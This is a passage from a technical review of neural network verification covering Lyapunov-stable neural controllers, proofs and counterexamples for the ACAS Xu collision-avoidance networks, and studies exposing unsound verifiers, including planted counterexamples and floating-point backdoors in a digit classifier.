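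Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, then trained networks that are easier to verify. They minimised the bounds the verifier would later compute, instead of the violation at single states, and split a box of states whenever its bound was too loose.

| Work | System | State variables | Time | Size of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
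| Dai and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Up to 3 hours, with training | Within a box of one full turn and speeds up to 5 |
| Dai and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1 day, with training | Within 0.75 m, 90° of tilt and speeds up to 4 m/s |
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 33 seconds | Within a box of angles and speeds up to 12 |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | Within 0.75 m, 90° of tilt and speeds up to 4 m/s |
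| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum, angle measured only | 4 | 94 seconds | Within 72° of upright |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours | Within 10 cm of the target height and 36° of tilt |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 49 seconds | 16 times that of Yang and colleagues |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 0.8 hours | 164 times that of Yang and colleagues |

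The certified region is only the part of each box where V is below the threshold. The last two gains are smaller than they look if they compare volumes, because an eight-variable region that grows 164-fold becomes only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction.

### A certified result with a coding error

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Clark and colleagues, 2023) combined a mixed-integer verifier with a fast search for counterexamples. Yang and colleagues ran their own verifier on models trained by this method and confirmed the results for a pendulum, a path-following vehicle and a cart balancing a pole. Verifying the cart model took 129 seconds, compared with 448 for the original verifier. Researchers in this literature seldom recheck other people's models.

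The recheck also exposed a mistake in Wu and colleagues' code. For a six-variable model of an aircraft that takes off vertically, they meant to check every state with all variables between −1 and 1, except those near the target, where all six are below 0.1 in absolute value. The code took the smallest of the six absolute values instead of the largest, so it skipped every state in which at least one variable was below 0.1 in absolute value.

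The intended cube fills one millionth of the box, but the code skipped 1 − 0.9⁶ of the box, or about 47 per cent. The skipped states include every state in which the aircraft is nearly level, and therefore the last part of every approach to the target. Wu and colleagues corrected the code in December 2023, but Yang and colleagues found that the new version could not finish training on the aircraft.

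The aircraft's guarantee therefore no longer has a valid proof, although Yang and colleagues report no starting state from which the aircraft fails. Shi and colleagues later verified the guarantee for the same kind of aircraft, but with a newly trained controller. Yang and colleagues also mention errors and reproducibility problems in Chang and colleagues' work on systems with more than two variables.

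### When the solver cannot handle the network

Progress was uneven even among groups with the same tools. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties*, trained controllers for machines whose equations are only partly known. For a pendulum, the learner started with a mass and a length each 20 per cent too low and corrected its model during training. They proved that a Lyapunov function for the learned model also works for the real machine if the model's remaining error is small enough.

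The theorem needs a valid Lyapunov function V, but dReal could not handle networks as large as the ones the researchers had trained. They therefore ran it only on "a simplified setting", a pendulum with smaller networks. They excluded a ball of radius 0.3, about 17 degrees for a pendulum at rest, and dReal found no counterexample in a region covering about 34.6 per cent of the state space. For the full-size pendulum network, they estimated a region of 37.4 per cent from a grid of simulated trajectories.

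Wei and colleagues report no solver check for their other two systems, which have three and four state variables, and list further work with verification tools as future work. The pendulum guarantee is complete for a reduced system. The guarantees for the other two systems remain open, since none of the later papers discussed here checks these networks.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Proofs for systems with two or three variables are now routine. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports verifying two-variable systems 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. Its results for larger systems are much weaker, partly because it treats time as continuous, which makes the bounds harder to compute. It tests three six-variable systems but does not prove any of them stable. One is a planar quadrotor, which it does prove never leaves a certain region.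 Another is a ducted fan, the kind of machine for which Chang and colleagues had relaxed their conditions. For a full quadrotor with twelve variables, the method produces a working controller but no proof.

Other recent papers show the same pattern. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) checks its regions with a solver but leaves systems with many variables to future work. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) gives only statistical evidence for its region for a quadrotor in changing winds. The quadrotor reached the target from all one million randomly drawn starting states.

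*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* is the one clear exception. It verifies a region for a quadrotor with ten state variables after less than ten minutes of training. Its certificate is a proof of contraction (any two trajectories in the region draw closer together) rather than a Lyapunov function for a single target. The method reduces the check of a whole box to its corner cases, which number 1,024 for ten variables and double with each additional variable.

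Hu and colleagues extend the original method to systems whose equations are unknown. They assume that the equations combine functions from a known list, such as x₁ and x₁x₂, and calculate the coefficients from measurements. The coefficients are exact if the measurements are exact and varied enough. They use 300 measurements for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and 50 for a magnet that holds up an iron ball, each of which has three state variables. For measurements with bounded errors, they derive a stricter condition that covers every set of equations consistent with the data.

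They also use a separate calculation to try to cover the small ball around the target that dReal does not check. Near the target the machine behaves almost linearly, and a linear system has a simple Lyapunov function. How far from the target this function remains valid depends on how sharply the equations curve. If that distance exceeds the ball's radius by enough, the two proofs together show that the machine converges to the target. For the Lorenz system, the ball's radius was 0.1 and the function was valid up to 0.83. For the magnet, the figures were 0.04 and 0.062.

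The last part of the proof is weak because Hu and colleagues estimate the curvature from sampled states inside the ball. The permitted radius is inversely proportional to the curvature, so the magnet's proof would fail if the samples missed a curvature about 55 per cent higher than the estimate. The proof also applies the estimate to states outside the ball, where they drew no samples. Both problems look fixable, because the kind of solver they already use could compute a strict bound on the curvature over a slightly larger ball.

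Other papers leave the gap open. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) treats a planar quadrotor in a light wind and confines the states where its condition may fail to a ball of radius 0.12. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) use networks that are positive away from the target by design, so they only have to verify that V decreases. They also exclude a neighbourhood of the target and state that the result "does not establish asymptotic stability of the origin", meaning convergence to the exact target.

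### Why this work continued

One reason is that the groups used the same test problems. The pendulum, the path-following vehicle and the planar quadrotor recur from paper to paper, so a new method has an obvious result to beat. Ledesma Martin and Pauli even reuse Wu and colleagues' division of the state space into cells. Shared code also mattered, since Yang and colleagues found the aircraft error by running and reading the code Wu and colleagues had released.

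The annual verification competition has also adopted the problem. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN contributed a stability benchmark based on the planar quadrotor. It is easier than the original task because a small ReLU network replaces the drone's equations. Each test concerns a random ring of states between two values of V, so solving one proves part of a guarantee for a simplified drone.

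The researchers seldom had to build a solver from scratch. Chang and colleagues used dReal, which came from earlier work on logic. Dai and colleagues used a commercial optimiser, and Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, which people were already using for image classifiers. Yang's team included three researchers from the 2021 control paper and developers of the verifier, so the people who needed the proof were working with people who could change the tool.

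Researchers had a reason to verify their own networks during training, because they could use any counterexamples as training data. A counterexample found after publication only spoils the result. Dai and colleagues found that adding counterexamples to the training set worked for the pendulum and usually for the planar quadrotor, but timed out after five days on the full quadrotor, where reducing the worst violation directly took about 66 hours. Yang and colleagues later found that a fast gradient search supplies good enough counterexamples, so the slow verifier is needed only after training.

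The small number of state variables probably mattered most, since barrier-function researchers also had open code and exact solvers. The pendulum has only two variables and the planar quadrotor six, few enough for a verifier to cover the region by splitting it into boxes. For the full quadrotor, which has twelve, the 2021 proof still applies only to the neural network that approximates the drone's dynamics.

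## The ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test case in neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one. Each network has only five inputs. Researchers have proved properties of these networks since 2017, but the first proofs did not establish whether two aircraft stay apart if one follows the advice.

The networks belong to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems developed with support from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. The part discussed here gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3.

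Engineers originally stored this advice in a table indexed by seven variables: the distance to the intruder aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that even after the table was thinned by a factor of 180, it still held 120 million states with five scores each and occupied more than 2 gigabytes. Older aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

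Julian and his co-authors therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, with an extra penalty for errors that would change the best-rated advisory. This cut storage by a factor of about 1,000. In simulated encounters the networks did better than the table on most measures, because they smoothed out some of its roughness. A later version used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers.

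### What Reluplex proved

Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that simulation could not rule out a wrong advisory between the simulated cases. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, looks for an input that violates a given property. Most of this search involves linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex method handles well. The search is hard because each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations.

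Reluplex avoids listing every combination of "on" and "off" neurons. It lets neurons temporarily have values that violate the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only after that neuron has needed five repairs. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The times below leave out runs that timed out.

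| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same encounter: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best-rated | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
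| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: "clear of conflict" is not the best-rated | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |
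| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Of the 171 pairs of a network and a property, Reluplex proved the property for 130, refuted it for 36 and left five undecided. This was a real advance, because general-purpose solvers had failed on most of a set of much simpler questions about the same networks.

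Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 failures of property 2. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers judged this harmless. The failure of property 8 was more serious because the counterexample showed a network disagreeing with the table. They wrote that retraining would address it, but they did not promise a proof. They also conceded that Reluplex computes with rounded numbers and that its safeguards do not guarantee soundness.

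### What the ten properties leave out

All ten are open-loop properties, so they say nothing about where the aircraft will be a minute later.

Property 3 illustrates the gap. It covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time, and researchers count any approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically as a near mid-air collision. If the aircraft are at the same height, they will have one whatever the network outputs. Property 5 applies even later, when the intruder is between 250 and 400 feet away with no vertical separation left, so the encounter already counts as a near mid-air collision.

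Both properties are still worth checking, because a network that failed them would be badly wrong. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer, who had co-written the Reluplex paper, called the properties "only sanity checks" that do not guarantee safety over time.

The 2017 paper did not claim otherwise. Its discussion of related work suggests combining Reluplex with an existing analysis of the table to verify that following the networks' advice "indeed leads to collision avoidance". It seems fairer to count this as a postponed guarantee than as a suggestion for anyone to take up, although the wording is tentative ("it will be interesting"). The missing proof concerns the paper's own networks, which the paper describes as intended for use on board aircraft, and any claim that those aircraft are safe depends on that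 proof.

### Closed-loop proofs for simpler networks

Julian and Kochenderfer made the first substantial attempt themselves. They built two open-source systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, inspired by early versions of ACAS X, and trained smaller networks for them. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks with 125 neurons each.

The method combines many open-loop checks into a closed-loop proof. It divides the possible encounters into small cells, and a verifier finds every advisory that a network could output in each cell. The method then starts from all the cells where an encounter can begin, computes which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeats this until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If no reachable cell contains a near mid-air collision, the system is safe for all time. Analyzing HorizontalCAS took 74 million cells, 14.8 billion verifier queries and 227 hours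 of processor time.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved a separation of at least 1,046 feet, but only under narrow assumptions. They assumed that the aircraft flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, that the intruder never turned, and that the aircraft turned exactly as advised. The proof failed when turn rates could vary slightly, and networks retrained to give more warnings tolerated a variation of only 0.2 degrees per second. They also could not prove safety when the two speeds were equal, or when the measured position could be wrong by 5 per cent. These failures may reflect imprecision in the method rather than a real danger of collision.

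VerticalCAS tolerated more variation in how the pilot flew, as long as the intruder stayed level. But if the pilot took three seconds to respond, near mid-air collisions became reachable, because the networks kept reversing their advice while the pilot was still following the previous advice. A rule against a second reversal solved this.

These proofs deliver the promised guarantee only for a reduced system. They cover different, smaller networks, and for HorizontalCAS they cover only one pair of speeds. A year later, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) said that the ACAS Xu networks still lacked a proof that no collision can happen.

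### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove the original 45 networks safe at every speed they had been trained for, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft and up to 1,200 for the intruder.

They made the problem as easy as they reasonably could. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The aircraft using ACAS Xu has perfect sensors and follows each new advisory immediately and exactly. A real system would face harder conditions, so a failure under these assumptions is strong evidence against it.

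Their method rounds the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can simply run it on each one. The search goes backwards in time:

1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small groups. With the coarsest rounding there were 1,267,200.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory then in force.
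3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states where a network really would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, that group of collisions cannot happen. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres), where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.
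5. Replay the path with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise, use finer rounding and search again.

Bak and Tran prove that this process must end in either a proof for the rounded system or a genuine counterexample. For the full range of speeds, the process usually found a genuine counterexample within a minute.

In one of these encounters, the networks cause the collision. The intruder starts 61,462 feet away, behind the aircraft and slightly to its left. It flies at 1,100 feet per second (about 650 knots), while the aircraft flies at 114. For seven seconds the advisory is "clear of conflict". At a distance of 54,540 feet it changes to "weak right", and the aircraft keeps turning right until its heading has changed by nearly 90 degrees. After 61 seconds the two are 254 feet apart. The starting positions and speeds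 in the paper imply that they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight.

Few drones meet an intruder flying at nearly the speed of sound, but Bak and Tran also found a collision with an intruder at 390 feet per second, or about 230 knots. It took more than two and a half minutes to develop. Shortly before the collision, the advice jumped from weak left to strong right as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where its measured direction switches from −180 to +180 degrees. The researchers suspect that this switch in the input caused the collision.

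For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved in 32 minutes that the system is safe when the networks' inputs are rounded. The proof relies on this rounding and checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second, so it also delivers the promised guarantee only for a simplified system. At 964 feet per second, they found a counterexample in the original networks, in which the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, just under the 500-foot limit.

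The guarantee that the 45 networks avoid collisions over their whole range of speeds is refuted. The 2017 proofs still hold because a network can satisfy all the proved properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

### Would simulation have found the collisions?

Developers had originally tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions, drawing speeds and directions uniformly. When both aircraft were at the same height, a batch contained about 17 near mid-air collisions on average. When the height difference changed, the average was 0.07, so a single batch would contain none about 93 per cent of the time.

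The simulations also missed less extreme collisions, those with slower intruders. In 150 million simulated encounters, the slowest intruder in any collision at the same height flew at 928 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 390. These figures don't estimate the risk in real traffic, where speeds and directions are not uniformly distributed.

Bak and Tran do not report running the original table on the same encounters, so their results show that the networks are unsafe, but not that compressing the table made them so. A slow aircraft may be unable to escape some fast intruders once they come into range. In another of their examples, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder was within range, and the aircraft still collided. The aircraft's low speed does not explain the case of the intruder from behind, where doing nothing would have been enough to avoid a collision.

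### A guarantee without a time limit

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a proof, valid for all time, about an abstract controller, and then check that the network never does anything the abstract controller would not. Most closed-loop verifiers follow a system only for a fixed number of seconds.

Their running example is a car that follows another one. If p is the gap between the cars, v the speed at which the gap is closing and B the strongest possible braking, the car can still avoid a crash as long as

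p ≥ v² / (2B).

A vehicle with a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared needs a gap of 10 metres. The abstract controller, which the paper calls a control envelope, may brake at any time. It may do something else only if the gap will still be large enough at the next decision. Each permitted action therefore keeps the gap large enough until the next decision, so it stays large enough however long the journey. Researchers can prove this rigorously, with computer assistance, using differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuous motion.

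The remaining question is only about the network, namely whether it chooses a permitted action in every state that satisfies the condition. If a sound verifier proves that it does, the guarantee also holds for the car with the network. This is an open-loop property, like the ten from 2017. But Katz and colleagues chose properties that seemed sensible for the networks, whereas Teuber and colleagues derive theirs from a proof about the motion of the whole system.

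The derived properties are harder to check because they contain squares and products, as in the formula above, and many conditions joined by "and" and "or". Fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a simple standard form. Teuber and colleagues approximate each curve with straight pieces on either side of it and divide the inputs into regions, each with a query that an ordinary verifier can handle. Their method produced about 19,000 queries for ACAS Xu, where a naive division could have produced up to 39 trillion. Some of the resulting counterexamples exist only because of the approximation. A second solver removes these by checking the exact formula, which is feasible because a ReLU network is linear within each small region.

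### Two safe cases and six unsafe ones

Teuber and colleagues took a control envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe and applied it to 270-neuron networks that advise climbing or descending, not to the 45 networks that advise turns. Their analysis covers cases where the intruder flies level and the aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 6 to 40 seconds.

Whether the network is safe depends on the previous advisory. It is safe after "do not climb" or "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. It is unsafe after any of the six advisories to climb or descend, and listing all the counterexamples took 3.7 to 5.5 hours for each. In one encounter, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advised a descent at the same rate, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

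The two proofs leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", so they do not cover a network that fails to warn the pilot in time. They also apply only to intruders in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even in the two safe cases.

The counterexamples may also include situations that never arise in an encounter that begins at long range, because the method combines every state in which a collision is still avoidable with every previous advisory. Bak and Tran's collisions are stronger evidence in this respect, because each encounter begins before the system becomes active.

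This report codes the two safe cases as fulfilling the promise for a reduced system, because they concern different networks and a restricted kind of encounter. The six unsafe cases refute the corresponding claim for the vertical networks but do not affect the verdict on the original 45 networks. All of this work counts as part of the single promise made in 2017, which is coded as refuted.

### The networks and the system that flies

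The best defense of ACAS X is that none of these networks was the real system. Katz, Barrett and colleagues called theirs an early prototype, Bak and Tran used the same term in their paper's title, and Julian and Kochenderfer described HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS as notional examples. But the prototype was more than an academic exercise. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reported that the FAA was then exploring a version of ACAS Xu with 45 networks.

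The regulators accepted a different design. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review from Stanford University and Lincoln Laboratory, Sydney Katz (not the Guy Katz of Reluplex), Moss and colleagues (2025) explain that ACAS X chooses its advice from an optimised numeric table, and they mention compression by neural networks only as research. The published standards include the system's logic as computer code, which manufacturers implement. ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, has an FAA technical standard. Before that, its developers flew 279 scripted encounters and tested it on flights across the United States for nine months. ACAS Xu also has a published standard. Large airliners must still carry the older system, TCAS.

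The collisions that Bak and Tran found and the Reluplex proofs both concern prototype networks, so neither is evidence about whether aircraft in service are safe. The reply doesn't change the coding, because the promise was about those prototypes.

The real system also has no guarantee that collisions cannot happen. Regulators judge it by how much it reduces the probability of a near mid-air collision in simulated traffic. For TCAS, the estimated reduction is about eightfold if one aircraft carries it and 62-fold if both do and the pilots follow the advice. Researchers have also applied formal methods to the table, and according to Teuber and colleagues, Jeannin's group found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe. Bak and Tran point out that a system can lower the average risk and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in their encounter with the intruder from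 behind.

### Recent work on the same networks

Most researchers who use the 45 networks today still study the open-loop properties. The 2026 verification competition included all ten properties, and Ladner and colleagues report a time limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 tests, some of which had originally taken days. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) returns to property 2 and bounds the probability of a violation. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still mentions the 2017 proofs as a sign that the technique could work for real-world networks. The networks are a convenient benchmark because they are small, public and familiar, and researchers can use them to show that a verifier is faster without modelling an aircraft.

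Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, return to the original memory problem. They estimate that the ACAS Xu table would need at least 4 gigabytes, while a current flight computer offers 512 megabytes. Building on earlier work by others, they run the network on every entry of the full table and store the entries it gets wrong alongside the network. In flight, the computer checks the stored entries first and uses the network only if the state is not there. Their networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries. The networks and stored entries together took up almost a thousand times less space than the full table for horizontal advice, and more than ten times less for vertical advice.

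The combined system is guaranteed to give the same advice as the table at every point of the table's grid, but the guarantee is weaker for states between those points. An earlier version of the method covered whole regions, but only for one pair of speeds and with no vertical separation. Christensen and colleagues also worked with the simplified open-source systems, and the tables for the full specifications are up to 10,000 times larger.

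More importantly, they prove a different property from the one left open in 2017. A network that copies the table perfectly also copies its mistakes, so someone would still have to prove that the table keeps two aircraft apart before concluding that the network does.

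## Neural network verifiers that certified false claims

A delivered guarantee can also fail, because a verifier is a program and can contain mistakes. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported a proof for every case in a benchmark of image classifiers. The proofs were unsound, but no other tool found a counterexample to contradict them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) attributes the error to the way Marabou used an external solver.

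### How a verifier bounds an output

Most leading verifiers calculate limits on what a network can output. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but loose, because the two neurons are never active together and so y never exceeds 1. A verifier using this bound to prove y ≤ 1.5 has to return "unknown".

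There are two ways to do better. The verifier can split the inputs at zero. One neuron is then off in each half, so y is at most 1. Or it can put a straight line above each neuron's output:

ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, combines such lines with splitting.

The calculation proves nothing if one of the limits is wrong. If a coding error puts a bounding line too low, or the program skips half of the inputs, it may "prove" a false property. Developers can easily overlook such an error because a limit that is too tight makes their tool look better than its rivals, whereas a limit that is too loose lowers its score and prompts them to look for the cause.

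### Counterexamples planted in advance

Competition organisers usually catch a false proof because another tool finds a counterexample. This method fails on the hardest cases, where nobody finds one. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to contain counterexamples they had chosen.

The researchers generated random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and randomly gave each input one of two labels. The property to verify was that the network's label stays the same when each number changes by up to ε, where ε was 0.2 or 0.5. For half of the inputs, they picked a random point near the edge of this range and trained the network to mislabel it. During the same training, they repeatedly attacked the network by searching for other nearby points that it mislabeled, and trained it to label those correctly.

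These two aims conflict, and correcting the network after one attack tended to undo earlier corrections. The researchers therefore trained it against the attacks from the last 300 rounds at once. When they used only the latest attack, no counterexample stayed hidden. They also made the network only slightly wrong at the planted point, since attacks find confident errors more easily. Finally, they ran much stronger attacks and kept only the planted points those attacks missed.

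This gave 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The researchers added 260 ordinary cases so that a developer could not assume every property was false. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from an input with the right label.

They then gave each verifier 100 seconds per case. Their percentages imply these numbers of false proofs:

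| Verifier | False proofs | Hidden counterexamples tested | Type of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 | Tanh and vision transformers |
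| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 | – |

All the false proofs concerned five of the 26 networks. No tool made a false claim about the 137 counterexamples in ordinary ReLU networks, the type that verifiers have supported longest. Because the researchers built the networks to catch verifier errors, the figures do not estimate how often a published guarantee is false.

The absence of false proofs is also weaker evidence of a verifier's soundness when the verifier proves little. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou certified no false claims on the average-pooling and tanh networks, but they proved none of the ordinary cases either. On the average-pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported proofs for 70 to 75 per cent of the ordinary cases, which would have looked like a clear lead over the other tools if the benchmark had not included planted counterexamples.

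α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason, since both rely on a library called auto_LiRPA to calculate their limits. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and outputs the average inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library gave wrong limits without any warning. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to its developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. The bug should not affect the Lyapunov proofs that Yang, Shi and their colleagues obtained with α,β-CROWN, because their controllers do not use pooling layers. Marabou's developers suspected the link to an optimiser called Gurobi, but the exact cause is still unknown.

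The researchers also deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large an error had to be for the benchmark to catch it. On the four networks they used, it caught none of them until they tightened the limits by at least 26 per cent or made the verifier randomly discard at least 38 per cent of the new subproblems at every split.

### The 2025 competition

The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed a version of SoundnessBench for the 2025 competition, although the benchmark had revealed errors in their own tool. At least half of the participants voted for it, which put it in the main track.

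This version was an easier test because it used only fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU neurons, and none of the layer types that had revealed the bugs. Anyone who read the description also knew that every case had a counterexample, so the test lost the protection that the ordinary cases had given. Marabou did not take part.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives error totals for the whole main track of 16 benchmarks. These totals include cases where a tool reported a violation but supplied no counterexample.

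| Tool | Cases solved | Errors, strict count | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

α,β-CROWN therefore had no recorded error on SoundnessBench or on any other benchmark in the track. SobolBox is a special case because it only samples a network's outputs, and its developer describes its "proved" verdicts as unsound. For the other six tools, recorded errors were rare. But most benchmarks have no known answers, so a false proof that no other tool could contradict would not appear in the table. One exception is a set of 100 logic puzzles that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester encoded as networks, half of them with a solution and half without.

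The organisers counted errors twice because they had found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another. Their second count accepted a counterexample if it came within one millionth of breaking the property. Ladner and colleagues explain in their report on the 2026 competition that a property can be true as written but false once its limits are relaxed, so a proof can be correct even when a counterexample is accepted. Some of the extra errors in the last column may therefore be correct proofs.

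Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on one fixed version of the software. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. They call this a compromise because the verdict in such cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

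### When the order of addition matters

Even a bug-free verifier's proof about exact numbers may not hold on a computer that rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), a function that some networks use between layers. With exact numbers, SoftSign never falls as x rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

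Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a neuron adds ten ones, then 1,000, then −1,000. The ones make 10, adding 1,000 gives 1,010, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 10, which is correct. If the computer starts with 1,000 instead, adding 1 gives 1,001, which it rounds back to 1,000. The same happens with the other nine ones, so subtracting 1,000 leaves 0.

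Suppose the property is that this neuron's output is at least 5, which is true of the exact sum. Even a verifier that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up will calculate an output of exactly 10 if it adds in the first order, because nothing needs rounding in that order. It then reports a proof, but a computer that adds in the second order outputs 0.

In practice the order of operations varies a great deal. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, several of whom develop verifiers, list some reasons in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Processors divide long sums among many parallel units. Software libraries pick whichever algorithm is fastest, and may merge two layers into one. ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, does not record the order of operations.

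### Backdoors that no verifier reliably caught

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its limits hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it actually runs. They proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, using sums much like the one above. They then tested eight well-known verifiers, one of them in three configurations.

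The researchers took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron whose output depends on how the computer calculates. In some environments this neuron stays inactive and the network classifies 98.11 per cent of the digits correctly. In others it triggers a backdoor, and accuracy falls to 0.11 per cent. One kind of backdoor depends on the precision of the numbers (32 or 64 bits). Three others depend on the order of addition, and the researchers designed them to be increasingly hard for a verifier to detect. They tested these three in eight environments, which differed in software library, processor type, and whether the network handled one image or ten at a time.

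| Backdoor reacts to | Environments that triggered it | Verifiers that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Every one with the targeted precision | 0 of 8 |
| Order of addition, easy | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

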